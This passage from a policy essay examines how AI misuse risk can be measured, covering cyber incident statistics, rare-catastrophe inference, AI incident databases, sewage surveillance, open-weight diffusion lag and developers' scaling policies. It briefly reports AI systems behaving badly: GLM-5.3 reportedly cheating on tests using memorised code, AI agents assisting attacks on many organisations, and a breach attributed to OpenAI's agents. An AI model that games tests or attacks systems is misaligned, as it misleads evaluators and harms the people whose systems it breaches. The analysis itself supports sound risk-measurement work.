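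Other evidence from the same autumn is consistent with this. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were repairing far more flaws than before, including more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month. It also reports that this rise in the leading indicator had not yet been matched by the lagging one, since experts had not seen a similar increase in attacks that used such flaws.

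#### How long would a real rise take to show?

In October 2025, the NCSC's Richard Horne said Britain's exposure to serious impacts was growing "at an alarming pace", partly because a high share of incidents were graded nationally significant. A year later, that share had halved. He also pointed to "highly significant" incidents, the second-highest category, which had risen from 12 to 18. In *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, Jarnecki (2025) cited the same 50% increase when he questioned whether British strategy was working fast enough. But with numbers this small, a difference of that size would occur about 36% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. Both men may have been right about the threat, but those two counts were weak evidence for it.

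If serious incidents rose by a steady 20% a year, and the counts kept swinging as widely around that trend as they did from 2024 to 2026, it would take nine or ten annual counts to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of statistical significance. By then, the yearly number of incidents would have grown four- or fivefold. If incidents doubled every year, four annual counts would probably be enough. These figures are rough because the estimate of the swings is based on only three years, but they suggest that this series would reveal only a very fast increase in time to be useful.

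### Surveys, losses and headlines

A survey can reach victims who never contact the NCSC. Britain's Cyber Security Breaches Survey asks organisations whether they have identified a breach or attack in the past year. In the 2025/26 edition, 43% of businesses said they had, the same share as the year before, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*. Ransomware fell to 1%, from 3% in each of the previous two years.

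The 43% mostly reflects phishing (deceptive messages sent to steal passwords or money), which affected 38% of businesses. A company that received one fake invoice counts the same as one that lost all its records, so the figure would not change if attackers sent the same companies ten times as many messages or did them ten times as much damage.

The answers also depend on what people notice. Breaches or attacks were reported by 69% of large businesses and 42% of the smallest ones. Criminals may target large businesses more, but those businesses also have more staff looking for attacks. techUK's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* says several high-profile attacks had made company boards more aware of the risk. Greater awareness could raise the number of reported attacks even if the real number stayed the same.

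New Zealand's NCSC (2026), which publishes figures every quarter, received 1,164 reports in the first three months of 2026, slightly more than the 1,131 in the previous quarter. The number needing specialist support fell from 90 to 77, but incidents in the top categories rose from 4 to 13. Three of the 13 were highly significant, the first in that category since the 2021/22 financial year, and the other ten were significant. A rise from 4 to 13 is just large enough to be unlikely by chance, but anyone who checks several categories every quarter will see a few changes like that by luck.

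The money that New Zealanders reported losing rose by 76% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, from NZ$3.2 million to NZ$5.6 million. But *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*, from New Zealand's NCSC, gives NZ$12.4 million for the third quarter of 2025, so a comparison that starts one quarter earlier shows a fall of more than half. The total swings so much because a few victims account for most of it. In early 2026, 42 incidents made up 97% of the losses. Individuals lost more of the money than organisations did, so the figure is closer to a measure of fraud than of attacks on essential services.

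Press reports can distort a count. In a 2026 lecture, Horne said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) says the count covered the year to May and that about 75% of the incidents had suspected links to states. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) places them all between January and May and attributes them all to hostile states. The monthly rate is 2.4 times as high in Computer Weekly's version. RUSI hosted the lecture, so its version is more likely to be correct.

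AI may also make it harder to decide what counts as one incident. According to ITPro, the security company CrowdStrike found that a China-linked group used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. This could be counted as one campaign or as more than 200 victims, and a national agency would see only the victims in its own country. If AI lets each group reach more targets, counts of campaigns will miss much of the increase.

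### What can a quiet decade show?

For catastrophes, the difficulty is that there is almost nothing to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. An observer who wanted to show that the true rate was below 1.5%, using only years without an epidemic, would need enough of them to make such a long quiet period unlikely at that rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the number of years, n, has to satisfy:

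(1 − 0.015)^n = 0.05

This gives about 198 years. To rule out a rate of 0.3% in the same way would take almost 1,000.

A less demanding approach compares how likely a quiet period is under each of the two rates. The chance of ten quiet years is 97.0% at the lower rate and 86.0% at the higher one, so ten quiet years favour the lower rate by only 1.13 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would be 53% confident in the lower one after those ten years. It would take about 91 quiet years to favour the lower rate by 3 to 1.

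A single epidemic would be much more informative than a quiet year, because it is five times as likely in a given year at the higher rate as at the lower one. It would take about 133 quiet years to cancel out that evidence. So an observer who relies on counts of catastrophes will learn very slowly until one happens.

These calculations also assume a constant rate. If AI raised the rate from 0.3% to 1.5% last year, researchers can learn almost nothing about the current rate from a century without an epidemic before then. Aviation regulators can learn from millions of flights a year, even when aircraft change. For a global catastrophe, each year provides only one observation, and researchers can't get more by adding countries to the sample.

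### What enters an AI incident database?

Official cyber counts often don't record whether the attacker used AI. Two public databases focus on events involving AI. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers launched in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system allegedly contributed to harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and sort news articles from around the world. It separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could plausibly have followed.

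Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Many entries in the database, such as fake videos of politicians and crashes involving self-driving cars, have nothing to do with hacking or biology. The increase could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more journalists writing about it, and we can't tell from the total how much each contributed.

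Changes in press coverage can create a trend in the counts even when the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose criminals use AI in 1,000 attacks every year, and journalists report AI's role in 2% of them one year and 4% the next. The count would double from 20 to 40. It could later fall if journalists stop mentioning AI once most criminals use it, just as they rarely mention that a fraudster used email.

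The databases also depend on someone discovering what the attacker used. The public learned about the GTG-1002 spying campaign because Anthropic found it and chose to publish. If the group had used an open-weight model, investigators might have found the break-ins without learning that AI was involved. A change in one company's publication policy could therefore change the number of known cases.

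Counts also depend on how an incident is defined. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, property loss or disruption to critical infrastructure. A failed attack would not count, but the AI Incident Database could include it as near harm. The report sensibly uses public incident statistics alongside model tests and expert assessments, because the statistics are a poor measure of how often harm happens. The databases are better for finding kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for, since a single well-documented case is enough to reveal one.

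### How early can monitoring detect an outbreak?

Infected people often shed a virus into sewage before they see a doctor, and some never see one. A laboratory can look for the virus among thousands of people at once by testing a sewage sample. In 2022, British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage although the city had no reported cases of paralysis. Polio paralyses only a small share of the people it infects, so doctors might have missed the spread for months.

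The head start is often shorter. In New Haven, Connecticut, in 2020, Jordan Peccia and colleagues compared coronavirus levels in sewage sludge with local test results. Changes in the sludge came six to eight days before the same changes in reported cases. But when the researchers dated each test by the day of the swab, the lead shrank to zero to two days. Most of the lead came from delays in reporting test results, which a health service could also reduce without testing sewage.

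Standard sewage tests look for particular pathogens, so they could miss an unfamiliar one. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software compares them with known organisms. The software can also look for unknown sequences that become more common from week to week, or for combinations of genes that suggest engineering. Sequencing would matter most for a virus that spread for weeks before causing recognisable symptoms.

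Viruses are hard to detect in sewage because nearly all the genetic material there comes from harmless bacteria and other sources. Suppose that when 1% of a city's people have recently caught a virus, one fragment in 100 million comes from it. Reading a billion fragments would then find about ten from the virus. If only 0.1% had caught it, reading a billion would find about one, which might not be enough to recognise a new threat. Reading ten times as many fragments would find about ten again, but would cost much more.

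Earlier detection could still save many lives. If infections double every week, finding the virus when 0.1% of people have caught it, rather than 1%, gives the city a little over three extra weeks to respond. In the formula for yearly risk, earlier detection reduces the harm from a successful attack. It might also discourage some attackers, if they expect a quick response to limit the effect.

This monitoring can save lives by catching an outbreak early, but it doesn't measure whether an attack is becoming more likely. If nobody releases a virus, the sewage looks the same whether the yearly chance of an attack is 0.3% or 1.5%. Better monitoring can also make the trend look worse, because it will find small natural outbreaks that doctors used to miss.

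### Do systems show strain before they collapse?

If AI misuse gradually weakens society, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis suggests, the strain might show before a collapse. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues set out the general idea in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). Some systems have a tipping point, where a small change pushes them into a very different state. A clear lake, for example, can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years and then turn murky.

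A system near certain kinds of tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. Similarly, a marble pushed away from the bottom of a bowl rolls back more slowly if the bowl is nearly flat than if it is steep. Because the effect of each disturbance lasts longer, successive measurements become more alike, and the effects of several disturbances can add up to wider swings.

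In a simple version, a share φ of each disturbance remains at the next measurement, and new random shocks have variance σ². The variance of the measurements is then:

variance = σ² / (1 − φ²)

The variance is 1.33 times that of the shocks if half of each disturbance remains (φ = 0.5), and about 5.3 times that of the shocks if 90% remains (φ = 0.9). So an observer could look for a rise in φ or in the variance without knowing exactly where the tipping point is.

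Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings questioned how well this works in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). They simulated systems that could collapse by chance, without approaching a tipping point. When they selected only the runs that had collapsed, the usual warning signs appeared much more often than they should have. A streak of bad luck moves a system steadily away from its normal state, which can look like slow recovery.

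Researchers who study famous collapses select their cases in the same way. They may find warning signs before most of these collapses, but this doesn't show how often the same signs appear in systems that never collapse. Boettiger and Hastings compare this to a prosecutor who confuses the chance of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the chance that the defendant is innocent given that evidence. In other work from 2012, they showed that short or noisy records are often not enough to distinguish a system near a tipping point from a stable one.

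Critical slowing down also requires a system that has a normal state, keeps recovering from small disturbances, and loses stability slowly compared with how fast it recovers. The risk of an engineered epidemic doesn't fit this well. If AI removes the last barrier to making a virus, more attackers can succeed, but recovery from small disturbances need not slow first. A deliberate attack is also a shock from outside, and a large enough one can overwhelm even a stable system.

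The conditions more plausibly hold for the recovery of essential services. Hospitals and power companies deal with many small failures, and it would be worrying if repairs started taking longer. But to distinguish φ = 0.5 from φ = 0.7 with reasonable confidence, an analyst would need roughly 126 measurements from each of two periods. With weekly data, each period would last almost two and a half years, during which both AI and the defences would have changed. The NCSC's three yearly counts are far too few, and the rise to 204 and the fall afterwards are not evidence of an approaching tipping point.

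Measuring recovery directly is more promising than searching for patterns in attack counts. If hospitals took three days to restore their systems after attacks last year and take six after similar attacks this year, that is a useful warning even if no tipping point exists. Regulators could also measure recovery in exercises, much as central banks run stress tests, so they would not have to wait for real attacks.

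### What could near misses add?

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they provide more data. Suppose that, on average, there are 100 detected near misses for every catastrophic attack. A catastrophe rate of 1.5% a year would then mean 1.5 near misses a year. We could reject that rate at about 95% confidence after two years without a near miss, while doing so from catastrophes alone would take 198 years without one.

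The calculation works only if the ratio of near misses to catastrophes is known and stays the same, and AI could change that ratio. If there are 20 attempted attacks a year and 5% succeed, there will be one success and 19 near misses. If AI raises the success rate to 50%, there will be ten successes and ten near misses. Anyone who counted only near misses would think the danger had almost halved.

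It is also hard to decide what counts as a near miss. Among cyberattacks, the failed attack on Poland's power grid is clearly one. In biology, Anthropic could not establish whether any of the scientists in its five published cases meant harm. If they didn't, counting those cases as near misses would mix ordinary research with attempted attacks. Blocked messages and flagged DNA orders raise the same problem in much larger numbers.

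People may not report near misses even when they recognise them, because a report can embarrass a company or reveal a weakness. Aviation deals with this through confidential reporting, which NASA has run for American pilots and other staff since 1976. The reports help investigators find hazards before they cause a crash. But people choose whether to submit them, so the number of reports doesn't show how often near misses happen. For AI, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting risk incidents and sharing near misses.

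Recording how far each attempt got would be more informative. In the earlier example with three barriers and 20 attempts a year, one attempt every five years initially gets past the first barrier. After AI makes that barrier easier, ten a year do. A count by stage would show this fiftyfold increase almost immediately, even though successful attacks would still be extremely rare.

Investigators can sometimes reconstruct these stages after a cyberattack, because a break-in leaves records on the victim's network even if the attacker gets no further. A failed attempt to make a virus may leave no evidence outside the room where it happened, and the person who failed has good reason to keep quiet.

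## How much time does a warning give?

Test results can give an earlier warning than counts of attacks and outbreaks, because a dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed frontier model, whose parameters the developer keeps private, and only later in models that anyone can run. This delay is the diffusion lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

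A warning gives defenders enough time if:

alarm's lead time + diffusion lag > time to notice + time to decide + time to put defences in place

Suppose an alarm goes off three months before a frontier model becomes dangerous, and open-weight models catch up six months after that. Defenders then have nine months before open-weight models are equally dangerous. If testers take one month to report the result and a government takes two to agree on a response, six months remain to carry it out. A defence that takes a year to build would be six months late. If the ability arrives in a jump, as it seemed to on AISI's Zero Energy range, defenders have only the six months it takes open-weight models to catch up.

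### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by testing an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that did as well, and comparing their release dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with an index that combines many tests of general ability. In October 2025, it found an average lag of three months. For the first five months of 2026, it estimated a lag of four months, with a gap in ability similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

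AISI made the same kind of comparison for hacking in mid-2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the short-task result more because it has many short tasks and only a few simulated attacks.

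Later results don't continue that decline. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on an index of cyber tests. In Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular says that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks. Irregular saw closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2, about eight months before GLM-5.3 came out. Epoch AI and Irregular use different tests from AISI's, so their figures don't show that the lag has grown.

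A model's lag can differ from one test to another. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind on AISI's short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put V4-Pro about eight months behind on overall ability. A planner could reasonably expect a warning to give four to eight months but shouldn't rely on eight.

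### Why the lag can mislead

All these figures describe abilities that open-weight models have already reached. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4-month gap can't show how long open-weight models would take to reach 60.

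This uncertainty is greatest for the abilities that worry defenders most. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Peter Haigh forecasts that open-weight models comparable to GPT-6 Astra will appear during 2027. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, so his forecast allows a lag of four to 16 months.

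One test suggests that Mythos Preview's lead was short. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's engine, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance, and GLM-5.3 came out only about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open-weight models. Mythos Preview was also no longer Anthropic's best model by then. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, far behind the leading American models on the same benchmark.

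Test material that a model saw in training can also distort the comparison. Irregular examined successful runs by GLM-5.3 in one set of tests and found that code the model had memorised from training contributed to about 80% of them. The model might do worse on code it had never seen. But Irregular has observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it isn't clear whether this makes the measured lag too short or too long.

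Some attackers buy access to closed models from illegal resellers instead of waiting for open-weight ones, so defenders have less time against them than the lag suggests. Defenders may have more time against other attackers, who still have to learn to use a new model and find computers that can run it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Price is a weak barrier. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

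AISI warns against applying its figures to other fields. In biology, the lag for chatbots could differ from the lag in hacking, and many design models have no lag because their developers publish the parameters at release. The time between a model's release and a real attack could still be long if laboratory work is as hard for novices as the 2025 trial suggests.

### How long do defences take?

If the time horizon doubles every four months, which is close to AISI's estimates for hacking, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months, or 2.8-fold in six months and 8-fold in a year. The table compares this growth with how long several responses take.

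| Response | Time needed | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a website offline | Hours | Almost none |
| Repairing a reported software flaw | Up to 90 days | 1.7-fold |
| Developing a vaccine (COVID-19) | 11 months | 6.7-fold |
| Passing a major law (the EU's AI Act) | Over 3 years | Too long to extrapolate |
| Building a national laboratory (UK) | About 8 years | Too long to extrapolate |
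| Replacing industrial control equipment | 10 to 15 years | Too long to extrapolate |

The 90 days come from software security. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* explains that someone who finds a serious flaw usually gives the software's maker up to 90 days to release a fix before making the flaw public. Users then have to install the fix. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out that security teams often test an update first, to avoid crashing their systems, and that many updates require shutting down a service.

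Attackers can now exploit that delay more quickly. Digital Today describes one flaw that attackers exploited 20 hours after disclosure and another that they exploited in less than ten. Attackers can also learn what was wrong from a published repair. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Even users who installed those updates immediately would have been too late. Security writers have suggested that organisations could respond faster by using AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software they run, without waiting for its maker. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) calls this a self-healing network.

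Industrial equipment changes far more slowly. NIST's guide to securing it puts the typical lifetime of components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for ordinary office technology. Operators can put a barrier between an old controller and the internet much sooner than they can replace the controller, so they may still have time to set up some defence within the lag.

Work on a vaccine for a new virus can start only once the virus has been identified. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine just under 11 months later. That work can't begin when an AI model passes a test, because the virus is still unknown, but governments can then prepare factories, trial plans and monitoring that would shorten the response to any outbreak.

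Governments can lose much of the time a warning gives them before they start to prepare. On 22 June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. The NCSC saw a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, less than three months after the warning. The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act, from April 2021 to August 2024.

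Software repairs can fit within a lag of four to eight months if organisations install them promptly. Work on the slowest defences has to start before a test reveals the danger. If a danger appears in a frontier model in late 2026 and the lag is six months, work on a laboratory that takes eight years to build would have had to start in the spring of 2019. The notable model then was OpenAI's GPT-2. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reproduces an estimate by the research firm Lyptus that GPT-2's hacking time horizon was 30 seconds.

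A late defence can still be valuable. Suppose a new ability raises the yearly chance of a large epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated for one scenario. If a defence that cancels the whole increase arrives six months late, the delay adds a one-time risk of about 0.6 percentage points. Without the defence, the added risk is 1.2 percentage points every year.

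### Buying time or building resilience?

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which AI abilities exist and who has them becomes harder as more developers learn to build them, so society also needs to reduce the harm an ability does once it has spread. They divide the ways to do this into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the damage. For an attack on a hospital's computers, that could mean deterring the criminals, keeping them out of the network, and restoring patient records from backups.

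Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, added a deadline to this idea in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). Reaching a given level of ability is expensive for the first developer but quickly becomes cheaper for others. Toner calls the time before others can afford it an "adaptation buffer". She would use it to strengthen defences, because permanently stopping an ability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and research. Her proposal depends on a frontier developer noticing the ability and telling people who can act on it. If the first model with the ability were open-weight, there would be no buffer.

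In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the adoption of AI by people and organisations, which they expect to take decades in many fields. Factories took decades to gain the main benefits of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. They think governments should aim for resilience, with defences that are useful whatever AI turns out to do. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, partly because a society that relies on that restriction has little protection when it fails.

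Both sides want better defences and doubt that anyone can contain AI abilities for long. Their disagreement matters most for how quickly to improve those defences. A government can improve hospital networks as it replaces old computers if it expects adoption to take decades, but it has to decide which hospitals to protect first if it expects a six-month buffer.

The release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was close to a deliberate use of Toner's buffer. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the model from the public because it feared the model could exploit flaws in networks worldwide. About 50 partners used it to search for flaws in important software, but *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* describes repairs falling behind the discoveries. Defenders had some months before GLM-5.3 appeared,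 but a shortage of people and time limited how much they could repair.

The flaws that AI helped researchers find in PHP, a widely used programming language, show how a planned head start can fail. Researchers reported the first flaw on 11 August, according to Hindustan Times' *Security flaws in PHP programming language sparks worldwide concerns*. The PHP Foundation planned to release fixes on 22 October. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* reports that details leaked and that one research team accidentally published a video of an attack. The foundation released the fixes a day early, ten weeks after the first report.

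Amazon recorded an attempted attack on a decoy system on 17 October, four days before the disclosure. Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk* also reports that about 1.5 million of 2.6 million computers in one survey ran versions of PHP that had no fix. Updating faster would not have helped their owners.

Many organisations protected themselves by switching off their websites, which takes only hours and doesn't require AI. In Britain, 32 government services went offline. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* said soon afterwards that there had been no reports of successful attacks, although Amazon described the flaws as widely exploited. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, since a simple precaution limited the damage when the planned repair came too late. But a power company or an intensive care unit can't always switch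 off a system while it waits for a repair.

The evidence gives weaker support to the idea that slow adoption provides safety. Slow adoption protects people when attackers are slow to use AI, but endangers them when defenders are, and a criminal group has no procurement department or patients to slow it down. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Open-weight models can help defenders too. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents, but it has AI engineers on staff, which most hospitals don't.

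None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view of the economy. The NCSC had also seen no new class of AI-enabled attack by the end of August, which fits their expectation of gradual change. For misuse, though, planning for a buffer of a few months looks safer than planning for one of decades, because preparing too early would do much less harm than preparing too late.

### Defences built ahead of need

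In late October 2026, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which it calls the world's first organisation devoted to AI and biosecurity. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that the government will provide £100 million and that OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and hopes to provide access to its models. The British company Basecamp Research will contribute its biological AI models and expertise.

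The companies' £200 million is in model credits, which, unlike the government's money, can pay for using AI but not for a building or a biologist's salary. The credits also cost their providers less than their face value if the computing capacity would otherwise be idle. They could still be useful, since a public laboratory might struggle to pay for large amounts of frontier AI.

The lab will be an independent non-profit and work with Britain's public health, animal health and defence science agencies. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. People can work on both before they know exactly what threat they will face. Earlier detection helps against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, so it is useful even if AI never increases the biological risk much.

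AI may not shorten vaccine development as much as it shortens design. In 2020, researchers designed the leading COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, but trials, manufacturing and approval took most of the next 11 months. The lab plans to work with Britain's medicines regulator to prepare for emergencies, which could cut some of that time. Eastern Eye noted that details of how the lab will operate were not yet available.

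The same package included £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £130 million for cyber defence. The cyber money is split between £60 million for the Cyber Shield project and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure. Paul reports in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* that the government had already used AI to find 500 previously unknown flaws in public-sector systems.

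AI companies are funding similar work elsewhere. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme, which began in May 2026, supports approved developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness, according to Hindustan Times. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have formed more than 15 partnerships to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

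Physical defences will take longer. In June 2025, the UK government's *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment* announced £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre in Surrey, which will study dangerous animal diseases. The centre should open in the 2033–34 financial year, according to Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng*. Some defences are ready sooner. Over the year to July 2026, the government opened a factory with Moderna that can make mRNA vaccines, started using a system to track biological incidents, and tested ways to sequence genetic material from wastewater.

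## Can rules that tighten step by step keep pace?

Incremental regulation responds to a rising risk in small steps. A government might first require AI developers to disclose their test results and serious incidents. If that evidence is worrying, it can send in outside inspectors, and later limit who may use a model or block its release. Ideally, the law names the trigger for each step in advance, so officials don't have to reargue the decision when a model reaches it. A council could treat a busy road the same way, by counting the cars every year and adding a crossing at 5,000 a day and traffic lights at 10,000.

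This approach tries to solve what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early can lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure shortens the wait for evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers from around the world agree, asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence.

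Suppose a strict rule would cost $2 billion a year in lost benefits. It has a one-in-five chance of preventing $20 billion of harm a year, and otherwise it would prevent nothing. Over ten years, imposing it at once costs $20 billion. If the government waits three years for proof, the expected cost is about $15 billion. Most of that is harm during the wait, and the rest is the cost of the rule, which the government imposes only if the danger turns out to be real. If disclosure settles the question after one year, the expected cost falls to about $8 billion.

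In this example, the result reverses once the possible harm exceeds about $82 billion a year. Imposing the strict rule immediately then becomes the cheapest choice, because even one year of waiting is too dangerous.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend sustained monitoring and early adjustment for harms that build up over time. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test models against preset thresholds before deployment. Catastrophic misuse belongs in both groups, since the risk can build up for years and then cause irreversible harm. A government could therefore begin with disclosure, but it would need to have the stricter steps ready before the evidence was complete.

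### What developers promised

Developers tried this approach before most governments did. In an if-then commitment, a company says that if a model reaches a certain capability threshold, it will add particular safeguards before going further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had published them by December 2025.

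Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI post by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

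The pledge had always been weaker than it sounded, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund thought a pause was unlikely even under the old policy, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have warned the public, whereas a report in which the company calls the risk too high and then justifies the release will get less attention.

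Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises to delay development when Anthropic has a clear lead, or when its competitors all have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both promises apply only to models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. A model that crossed only a biological threshold would need safeguards, but the policy promises no delay in that case. Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It did so in November, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security.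 According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), no incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders can't plan around such decisions, because no published trigger would have led them to expect this one.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

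Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels", with earlier alerts that give the company time to plan a response. In the February 2025 version, the company said that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

All three companies have good reason to worry about acting alone. But if each may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless release can loosen the rules for everyone. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it could lower its safeguards, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

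These policies also change quickly. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, some with only minor edits. The first required tests every three months, but the company found that this led staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, so it changed the interval to six months. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between its models and the next threshold, because the science couldn't support a precise number. These are sensible corrections, and a legislature would have taken much longer to make them.

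The freedom to revise thresholds also makes a company's promises hard to check. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, and in June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold so that the model would pass. But when a company sets the threshold, runs the tests and announces the result, the public has to trust it at each step.

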